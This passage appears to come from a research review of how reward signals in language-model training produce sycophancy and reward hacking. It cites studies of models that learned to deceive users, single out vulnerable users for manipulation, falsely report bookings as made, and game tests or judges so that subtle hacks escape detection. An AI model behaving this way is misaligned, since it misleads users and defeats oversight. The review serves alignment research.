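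Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the raters' choices. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices exactly, the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. The average log odds can favor one kind of response while the average win rate favors the other. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth loses 99% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average score is about 0.09 lower, because the one response that nearly always loses lowers the average more than the nine narrow winners raise it.

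The bias they describe is a preference for whatever the user seems to believe, not for one side of a debate. Balancing the data between left and right, or between two schools of medicine, wouldn't remove it, because raters could still reward agreement with users on either side.

They also conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the mistake. The 23.4-point margin in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture, but the overall figures don't, since HH-RLHF leans towards agreement at least as much. None of these papers tests the conjecture directly.

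### How often reward models favour the mistake

To find out how often real reward models meet the condition, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the 128 responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

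The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, but they scored the mistake higher on a large minority. The true share of prompts where they favour the mistake may be lower. The paper acknowledges that the instruction to be supportive also changes the tone, and reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging tone regardless of content. One of the questions is also about the model's favourite colour, where the user has made no clear mistake.

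The researchers then had a different model write ordinary responses to the same prompts and kept the highest-scoring of N attempts. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and fell on the rest. This was expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the responses. But the test does show that a bias measured on one model's staged responses carries over to another model's ordinary ones. The second model also agreed with mistaken users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

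Their proposed correction subtracts an amount λ (lambda) from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest amount that stops agreement from rising above its starting level is

λ = β × ln(M_agree / M_correct)

or zero if this is negative. In the 60% example λ comes to 0.41, which is just what the raters' taste had added. The paper proves that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest in KL divergence to the policy that uncorrected training aims for. It therefore changes as little as possible of what the raters taught. Since a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, the paper also derives a single one that holds the average rate of agreement in place.

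Shapira and colleagues didn't test the correction, though they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy. The correction requires a detector that recognises agreement, however politely it is expressed, and a way to know that the user's belief is false. During training, a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The correction also only keeps agreement at its starting level, so it wouldn't remove any sycophancy the model had before reinforcement learning.

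### Evidence that models find the slope

Early evidence from a production system was mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2. The model gave more biased feedback on arguments that users said they liked or disliked, and it more often repeated a user's false claim about who wrote a poem. But sycophancy was present before this training began. When the researchers instead used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured fell.

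The same reward model did worse on hard cases. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote a persuasive response in support of each one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction with a full explanation 45% of the time. They then sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception from a sycophantic model and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, that response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic response above an available truthful one.

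A model can also please a rater by making a wrong answer look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concludes that an imperfect training reward taught its models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. In a follow-up, the researchers trained on actual correctness instead. Correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers grew much less than under the imperfect reward. On question answering, people often marked the new model's answers "unsure" because it hadn't been trained to explain itself convincingly. Some of the first models' approval therefore came from persuasion. The later theory of Shapira and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, since a few very persuasive wrong answers are enough to shift a strongly optimised policy toward them.

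Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, similar to thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. If the text of a conversation reveals which users are vulnerable, training can reward different behavior toward them than toward other users. The simulation included vulnerable users by design, so it doesn't show how often real feedback would have the same effect.

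Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a much milder form of tailoring in 14 released models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message that invited undue agreement raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points (range 0.3 to 21.4). A profile of somebody else made little difference. Even without profiles, the models wrongly went along with 34% of messages from users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Raters in the preference data also favoured agreement more strongly when users signalled that they didn't want disagreement. This suggests that the models may have learned the behaviour from preference data, but the experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

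### Machine judges have tastes too

When the rater is a language model with a rubric, the rubric's wording can reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, write grading rubrics for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 qualities that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each one, they used GRPO to train one 3-billion-parameter model on a rubric that favoured the quality and another on a rubric that favoured its opposite.

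After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the quality agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite. A model trained with a neutral rubric was in between, at 37.9%. The gap was small, but it went in the same direction in all 20 pairs. It grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end, and was still growing when training stopped. For 20 qualities picked at random, the gaps went in both directions, so the problem comes from particular rubrics.

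A model can please an automated rater without writing anything that looks like flattery. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, with a judge scoring each story against a fixed rubric. The training score climbed almost to its maximum. But when GPT-5.2 compared the new stories with the original model's, the new stories' win rate levelled off at around 55% to 65%. The stories also grew more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

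No human reader would take stray foreign words in a story as an attempt to please. The judge may not have rewarded them, but only failed to penalize them, giving stories with and without them the same score. Faults can spread even when scores are tied, just as one passing response can crowd out another under a pass/fail check. Either way, the model has adapted to how this judge scores stories, and a person who looked only for compliments would miss that.

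OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unintended change in ChatGPT's word choice. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. Users who had picked a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", almost 80 times as many per response as other users. OpenAI had designed one training reward to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, that reward gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same task.

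OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company thinks that reinforcement learning spread the style and that later training on the model's own outputs strengthened it. OpenAI is explaining its own product here, not reporting a controlled experiment. The case is still a good example of how a preference in the reward becomes a habit in the model, because the preference was so odd that it is hard to think of another source for the habit.

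### A habit or an aim

A model could earn high scores from a judge through fixed habits, such as giving praise, writing at length and mentioning goblins. It could also work out what the judge likes and supply it, which is closer to what "rater-pleaser" suggests. Both kinds of model may earn the same scores throughout training, but if the judge changed, the first would keep its habits while the second would look for clues about what the new judge likes.

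The goblin references look like a habit. They appeared even in conversations with people who hadn't asked for a nerdy assistant, where they didn't please anyone in particular, and OpenAI eventually had to give one of its models written instructions to leave them out. Singling out the vulnerable 2% of users looks closer to pursuing an aim, since those models treated users differently according to what would work on each. The profile experiment is in between. Its models adjusted to each user, but a simple rule, such as agreeing with whatever view the conversation makes most likely, would have the same effect.

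Developers can list habits and penalise them one by one, as OpenAI did when it removed the goblin reward and filtered its training data. Penalising known habits would do less against a model that looks for whatever the current judge rewards, because the model would find something else the judge rewards.

### Why the pressure outlasts the task

A judge's graded score keeps producing updates after a pass/fail check would have stopped. Training on an imperfect score after it has stopped improving the work is called over-optimisation. Motwani and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton with showing how the measured reward then keeps rising while true quality falls.

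GRPO can make the problem worse as the model improves. In the earlier example, a right answer adds 1.10 to the score and agreeableness adds 0.41. If a group of eight responses has two of each combination, correctness accounts for most of the spread in the scores, and being agreeable instead of blunt raises a response's advantage by about 0.7. Suppose that later in training all eight answers are right and half are agreeable. The scores now differ only in agreeableness, and GRPO rescales that difference so that the agreeable answers get an advantage of +1 and the blunt ones −1. This gap of 2 is nearly three times the earlier 0.7, although the judge still adds 0.41 for agreeableness.

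Motwani and colleagues saw this kind of turning point when they trained models for 200 steps on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. The score on the chosen criterion rose throughout, but overall story quality rose for about 100 steps and then declined. After that point, a model trained on plot, for example, was either improving its plot score at the expense of the rest of the story or learning to write what the judge wrongly scores as a good plot.

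A KL penalty is the usual safeguard, but it limits useful changes along with harmful ones. When Motwani and colleagues added one to their method, the trained model won 50.5% of comparisons with the original model, no better than chance. It won 73.9% without the penalty.

### Better labels

The most direct response is to reduce the preference for agreement in the ratings themselves. The near-zero lean toward agreement in Community Alignment suggests that this is at least partly possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using broader pools of annotators and checking whether agreement wins too often when the user is wrong. Developers could then give more weight to comparisons in which a correction deserved to win.

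Rewarding truthful responses over sycophantic ones depends on raters being able to tell them apart. Sharma and colleagues showed pairs of such responses to crowdworkers who had not stated the misconception themselves and could not look anything up. The crowdworkers mostly preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More labels from the same people won't fix that, but fact-checking tools, experts or other models might help. Reward models can also sometimes detect sycophancy better than their usual scores show. Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 reward model favoured sycophantic responses less when they simply added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers.

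Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, doubts that better preference data can ever be enough. Cheng argues that raters combine many considerations into one choice, and that agreement with the user is a simple feature that still comes through in those choices. Cheng proposes asking people what is wrong with a response instead of which response is better. The paper reports no experiments, and Community Alignment, which also uses preference labels, is some evidence against its argument. Still, asking what is wrong seems better for catching a false answer with a pleasant tone.

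Making new comparisons between responses during training can also help. Motwani and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model compare eight stories with each other, and used each story's share of wins as its reward. With the same fixed rubric, this raised the win rate over the original model from 57.5% to 69.6%. Introducing a new criterion every 100 steps raised it to 73.9%, and the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred its stories 70.5% of the time when comparing them with the original model's. But when Claude Opus 4.5 marked the stories against a rubric, the trained model scored 40.0 and the original 40.8.

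When stories are rewarded by their share of wins, the model still earns more by pleasing the judge more. Some story in the group always wins, however good they all are, so stories that match the judge's consistent tastes will keep earning reward. Changing the criteria probably helped by keeping the model from learning too much about any one of the judge's weaknesses.

### Several judges, or a cap on the score

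Developers can also combine several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. This works well against quirks that the models don't share. If one of three models rewards stray foreign words and the other two don't, taking the lowest score counters that quirk. Combining scores doesn't correct a bias that all the models learned from the same raters. If each model adds 0.41 for agreeableness, the average and the lowest score both rise by 0.41. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested differed greatly in size and design, yet they favoured the mistaken user about equally often. They may not have erred on the same prompts, but the similar rates suggest that variety alone is unlikely to cancel the bias.

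Capping the score deals with over-optimisation more directly, because every response above the cap counts as equally good. With a cap of 1.0 in the running example, a blunt right answer (1.10) and an agreeable one (1.50) both count as 1.0, so being agreeable earns no extra reward once the task is done.

The cap doesn't change scores below it, so an agreeable wrong answer still scores 0.41 more than a blunt wrong one. A model that can't solve the problem therefore still gains by being pleasant. A wrong answer can also reach the cap by being appealing. If it beats an equally wrong but plain answer 73% of the time, it gains a full point, reaches the cap and ties with the right answer. The developers' cap would then cause a wrong answer to be accepted as right, based on a judge's opinion instead of a test.

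The cap is also hard to set because a reward model's scores are only relative, so 1.0 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Developers can address this by comparing each score with the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They would still have to decide how far above the reference a response must score, and the judge's scores would still determine which responses met that threshold.

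## Whether the format or the source of the score matters more

Most of the graded scores discussed so far came from judges, and most of the pass/fail scores came from programs. If models trained on graded scores seem more inclined to please a rater, the cause could therefore be either the format or the source. If it is the format, a developer worried about flattery could keep the same raters and round their scores to pass or fail. Pass/fail votes from people, graded scores from programs, and a few experiments that used one judge in both formats help to separate the two effects.

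### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

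The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The votes may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The statement also describes thumbs votes as an established part of how OpenAI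 shapes its models, so the votes may not have been new to training. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change the votes caused.

OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a model trained to win votes would probably do well in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

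### How yes/no votes become a graded score

A checker gives the same response the same verdict every time, but users don't. Suppose 50% of users would give a thumbs-up to a blunt answer and 60% to an agreeable one. Each vote is worth 1 or 0, but over many votes the blunt answer averages 0.5 and the agreeable one 0.6.

The usual training objective depends only on these averages. If a response gets a thumbs-up with probability m, the best policy under a KL penalty is the same as if the response had received a graded score of m. With a β of 0.04, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 12. Single votes are noisier than graded scores, so training on them may take longer to pick up the gap, but on average it pushes in the same direction.

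Developers may not have a vote on every response, but they can train a model to predict votes from the ones they do have. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users could attach to its chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The team trained a network to predict the probability of a heart, using a million messages labelled 1 if they had a heart and 0 if not. This turned binary labels into a score that could take any value between 0 and 1.

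They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside the scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

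The trained models became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the version with the smaller weight.

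This is better evidence than the GPT-4o case that votes can change a model's behaviour, because only the weight on the votes varied. But it still involves a fitted model with graded outputs, so the fitting could be the cause. Williams and Carroll avoided that step by training mainly with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns directly from responses marked good or bad, without a separate reward model. Simulated users provided the marks. A booking assistant still learned to tell users it had made a booking when its booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error. Binary labels therefore don't prevent a model from learning to please its raters, even when the labels aren't first converted into graded scores.

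### Graded scores with nobody to please

A program can also award partial credit. Suppose a model has to write a function that says whether a number is prime, and seven of the ten tests use numbers that aren't. A function that always answers "no" passes 70% of the tests, while a sincere attempt that runs out of time on four large numbers passes only 60%. If the score is the share of tests passed, training favours the useless function. A pass/fail score gives both of them 0. Scoring code on its running time has a similar weakness, because code can run faster by skipping checks for unusual inputs. In these cases the graded score gives the model an opportunity to game the checker but no reason to flatter anyone.

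Partial credit can still be worthwhile. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared it with all-or-nothing scoring when training a model on programming problems. The model trained with partial credit scored 61.0 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench V5, while the model trained with all-or-nothing scoring scored 59.2. Completely correct programs were rare early in training, so partial credit gave the model more to learn from and made the rewards less variable. The 1.8-point gap is small, and the benchmark doesn't show whether either model learned to exploit the tests.

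A badly chosen graded rule can do much worse than a pass/fail one. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a pass/fail rule, which checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, with a graded rule based on Jaccard similarity, the number of different words two texts share divided by the total number of different words across them. If the reference is "12 metres", the correct sentence "The pole is 12 metres tall" scores 2/6, and the wrong answer "13 metres" gets the same score, 1/3. With one training algorithm, the pass/fail rule raised average accuracy on school maths from 43.4% to 57.2%, while the graded rule lowered it to 41.7%. The graded rule also did worse in the other five comparisons, which used different algorithms or subjects. These comparisons changed the rule along with the format, so they are better evidence about word overlap than about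 graded scores in general.

### Scoring a model's confidence

Graded scores from a program can also discourage the guessing that ordinary pass/fail rewards encourage. *Beyond Binary Rewards* asks the model to state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. A program then gives the response

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out at

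p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears only when the model states its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a model gets the best average score by stating the true probability, p, that its answer is correct. That alone doesn't make it a safe reward. Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. According to the paper, earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could teach models to do this, particularly larger ones. With the point for correctness included, a deliberately wrong answer earns 0, while an honest attempt earns p² on average.

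The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, adds log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* points out that this rule can favour wrong answers even when correct ones earn an extra point, because its penalties have no limit. With that extra point, an honest attempt earns on average p minus the entropy of the outcome in nats, and this total is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with q = 0, which scores 0.

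The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
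|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone improved calibration on HotpotQA but made it worse on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, that model's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Training on the combined reward led to much better calibration with almost no loss of accuracy.

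The model with the combined reward also learned to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which could explain part of the gain. When the model trained only on correctness was asked to write this kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the combined-reward model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The combined-reward model was still far from perfectly calibrated, and on unfamiliar questions it often gave competing answers confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

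### One judge in two formats

Su and colleagues also tested each of two judges in both formats. One was a 72-billion-parameter language model, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate the larger model's verdicts. Each judge compared the last line of a response with an expert's reference answer and decided whether they matched. The reward was the judge's verdict in the pass/fail runs and the probability it assigned to a match in the graded runs.

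The table gives the average accuracy of the trained models for three training algorithms.

| Task and algorithm | Text match, pass/fail | 72B judge, pass/fail | 72B judge, graded | 7B judge, pass/fail | 7B judge, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, REINFORCE | 57.2 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| School maths, REINFORCE++ | 56.5 | 61.6 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 61.3 |
| School maths, RLOO | 58.5 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
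| College exams, REINFORCE | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| College exams, REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| College exams, RLOO | 26.3 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

Replacing the text match with a judge, while keeping pass/fail rewards, raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.8 to 5.5 points. Changing a judge's scores from pass/fail to graded had no consistent effect. It raised accuracy in five comparisons and lowered it in seven, with changes from −1.5 to +3.9 points. It made almost no difference on maths, probably because a judge's graded scores for whether two numbers match are already close to 0 or 1.

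The source mattered even more in longer runs. When Su and colleagues increased the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the college exams fell from 26.2% to 16.9% for models trained on the text match, but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% for models trained on the 7B judge's pass/fail verdicts. Both rewards were binary, so the format can't explain the difference.

The judges' advantage may be slightly exaggerated, because the 72B judge also graded the final tests. A large bias is unlikely, since GPT-4o's grades matched the judge's very closely. The results are more limited as evidence about flattery, because the judges compared one line with a reference answer, which left the models little room to raise their scores through flattery. Accuracy scores also wouldn't show whether a model had become more flattering.

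### When the judge reads the whole response

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) wanted models to make fewer false statements when answering ordinary requests. For the pass/fail reward, a language model compared each complete response with documents from the web and gave the response a 1 unless it found a contradiction. For a graded reward called VeriScore, the same language model split the response into separate claims, and the reward was the share of claims that the documents supported.

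| 8-billion-parameter model | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Pass/fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare the quality of answers to general requests. The model trained on VeriScore became more accurate but wrote vaguer answers, and the paper describes it as favouring trivially true statements. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in quality.

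Chen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the format, but the two rewards also measure different things. The pass/fail reward checks for contradictions, so a true claim that the documents don't mention passes, whereas VeriScore counts it as unsupported. That alone would encourage a model to stick to safe generalities. The two systems also retrieved different amounts of text, and the team stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the damage to quality, while the others typically ran for 2,000.

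Two further experiments come closer to separating the effects of format and source. In one, the team converted VeriScore to pass/fail by passing any response that scored at least 0.5, but the quality of the model's answers still fell. In the other, the judge looked for contradictions in the whole response, as before, but rated it from 0 to 10. This time the model learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles.

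The rating experiment is the best evidence here that the format itself can matter. The judge's instructions were to give 8, 9 or 10 when it was very confident that a response had no errors. If two responses were both accurate, the difference between an 8 and a 10 didn't measure accuracy, but the model could still earn the extra points through style. Pass/fail grading would have given both responses a 1.

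*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that rewarding the share of supported claims gave slightly better accuracy on individual claims than a 0/1 reward, but little advantage for whole responses. Graded factuality scores therefore don't always do worse, and the details of the scoring system probably explain much of the gap that Chen and colleagues found.

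Their pass/fail reward also had a weakness, because a single contradiction fails the whole response and so makes longer answers riskier. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, a response with 10 claims passes about 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21%. Training cut the 8-billion-parameter model's average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6, so in this case the shorter answers were an improvement. But in a separate test, when the team set β at 0.001 instead of 0.003, the model exploited the reward by giving answers too short to be useful.

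The reward for short questions could have failed in the same way. It counted "I don't know" as a pass, which removed the incentive to guess, but a model could have earned full marks by giving that reply every time. The trained model instead declined to answer 55% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Chen and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the correct answers. So with this judge, the pass/fail format reduced one kind of gaming but still let the model pass by saying less.

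### What a threshold removes

Developers can make any reward model binary by choosing a threshold and passing every response that scores above it. All passing responses then get the same reward, and so do all failing ones, whereas the cap described earlier preserves differences between scores below it. With a threshold, a quality that raises or lowers a response's score affects the reward only if it moves the response across the threshold.

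In the earlier example, correctness added 1.10 to a response's score and agreeableness added 0.41. Suppose other qualities also vary from response to response, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.0. The pass rates are then:

| | Blunt | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54% | 69% |
| Wrong answers | 16% | 28% |

With a very small β, the best policy keeps the passing responses in their original proportions. If right answers were equally likely to be blunt or agreeable at the start, the odds of an agreeable one rise to 0.69/0.54, or about 1.3. With the original graded score and a β of 0.1, they would have risen to about 58. Actual training can still widen a small lead.

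A stricter threshold makes the remaining bias worse. At 3.0, only 2.9% of the blunt right answers would pass, compared with 6.7% of the agreeable ones, and the ratio would rise to 2.3. Fewer responses can pass on correctness alone, so agreeableness more often determines whether a response passes. A looser threshold reduces this bias but accepts more wrong answers, and it can be easy to reach by padding. Under the 0.5 threshold on VeriScore, a response with four supported claims out of ten fails, but it passes with six out of twelve after adding two obviously true claims.

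Applying a threshold to a judge's scores also preserves any blind spots the judge has. Williams and Carroll tried to stop manipulation by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. Some versions of this filter gave a yes/no verdict, and one used a five-point harm rating with a cutoff of 2. None was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this.

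Users who vote thumbs-up or thumbs-down also apply thresholds, but each user has a different one. A slightly more agreeable response meets a few more users' thresholds, so its average reward rises. With a single fixed threshold, making a response more agreeable doesn't raise its reward if it already passes.

The simple claim is therefore right that, if a judge always gives the same verdict on a given response, pass/fail scoring removes the reward for pleasing that judge further once a response has passed. The ratings experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this for a judge's taste in style, but none of these same-source comparisons measured sycophancy. The rest of the claim is wrong, because people's yes/no votes can reward flattery just as graded scores do, and a graded score from a program gives a model no reason to flatter anyone, though the model may learn to exploit the score in other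 ways.

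## What happens when tests and judgements are added together

A judge who reads the code can catch problems that tests miss, such as a date-conversion function that stores the expected outputs. A judge can also reward a model for admitting what it did. The simplest way to combine the two is to add a weighted score from the judge to the pass/fail test result and use the sum as the reward.

### How much the judge should count

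As a made-up example, suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, and the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 1, is multiplied by a weight w. The judge gives 0.8 to an honest solution that works, 0.6 to an honest attempt that fails the tests, and 0.1 to a hack that passes them. With a weight of 1, the totals are 1.8, 0.6 and 1.1. The honest solution scores higher than the hack, whereas they would tie on the tests alone. But a model that can't solve the problem still earns more by hacking than by making an honest attempt. The failed honest attempt scores higher than the hack only if w is above 2.

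A heavy weight also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose the same judge gives 0.9 to a wrong answer with a confident explanation and 0.4 to a right answer with a terse one. If w is above 2, the wrong answer earns more, even though it failed the tests. So with this judge, no weight can both deter the hack and keep the right answer's reward above the wrong one's. A suitable weight exists only if the judge penalizes hacks more than it rewards confidence.

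Judges also miss some hacks. Suppose a hack always passes the tests, and the model's honest attempts pass 30% of the time. If the reward drops from 1 to 0 whenever the judge catches a hack, hacking earns more reward on average than honest attempts until the judge catches 70% of hacks. Subtracting a further point for each caught hack lowers that threshold to 35%. On an easier task, where honest attempts pass 90% of the time, those thresholds fall to 10% and 5%. So the judge has to be most reliable on the hardest tasks, which is also where Wu and Tang's models turned to rewriting tests.

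Catching some hacks also changes which ones remain. If the judge catches an obvious hack 90% of the time and a subtle one 20% of the time, the obvious hack earns 0.1 on average and the subtle one 0.8. With a β of 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of the subtle hack against the obvious one by about 40 million. The model may hack less overall, but the remaining hacks will mostly be ones this judge usually misses.

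### Letting the checker decide first

Developers can avoid choosing a weight by using the judge only to rank responses that got the same verdict from the checker. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe a method of this kind called HERO, which they developed at Meta for maths problems. For each prompt, it sorts the responses into passes and failures. Within each set, it finds where a response's reward-model score falls between the lowest (0) and the highest (1), and calls on that position to set the reward:

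failing response: −α + 2α × position

passing response: 1 − β + 2β × position

Here β is half the width of the band of scores for passing responses, not the weight on the KL penalty. With α and β both at 0.05, failing responses get scores between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing responses get scores between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose two passing responses have reward-model scores of 2 and 5, and two failing ones have scores of 1 and 6. HERO gives the passing responses 0.95 and 1.05, and the failing ones −0.05 and 0.05. The reward model alone would have ranked the failing response with a score of 6 first.

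The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems at a time and compared HERO with each of its two components. On the tests where a program often can't recognise a right answer, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the reference answers.

| Training problems | Reward | Accuracy, easy-to-check tests | Accuracy, hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
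| Easy to check | Checker only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Checker only | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO had the best average in every setting, including with a second, weaker model, but not the best score on every benchmark. On one set of 250 hard-to-check problems, the weaker model scored 28.4% with HERO and 31.6% with the checker alone. Blending the two scores without first sorting the responses tended to make training unstable.

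Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the failures. When Tao and colleagues gave all passing responses the same reward and ranked only the failing ones, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-check tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check ones. One reason may be that checkers reject many right answers. Ranking the failures lets some of these earn slightly more than the wrong answers. On 750 responses to hard-to-check problems, one widely used checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones, and another accepted 10% of the right ones. The reward model, with a loose threshold, accepted 92% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones.

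HERO limits how much a model can gain by appealing to the judge, since a high score from the judge can't lift a failing response above a passing one. But a low score also can't push a hack that passes the tests below an honest attempt that fails. The hack gets a reward of at least 0.95 and the honest attempt gets at most 0.05, even if the judge scores the honest attempt much higher. The judge can only rank the hack below other passing responses.

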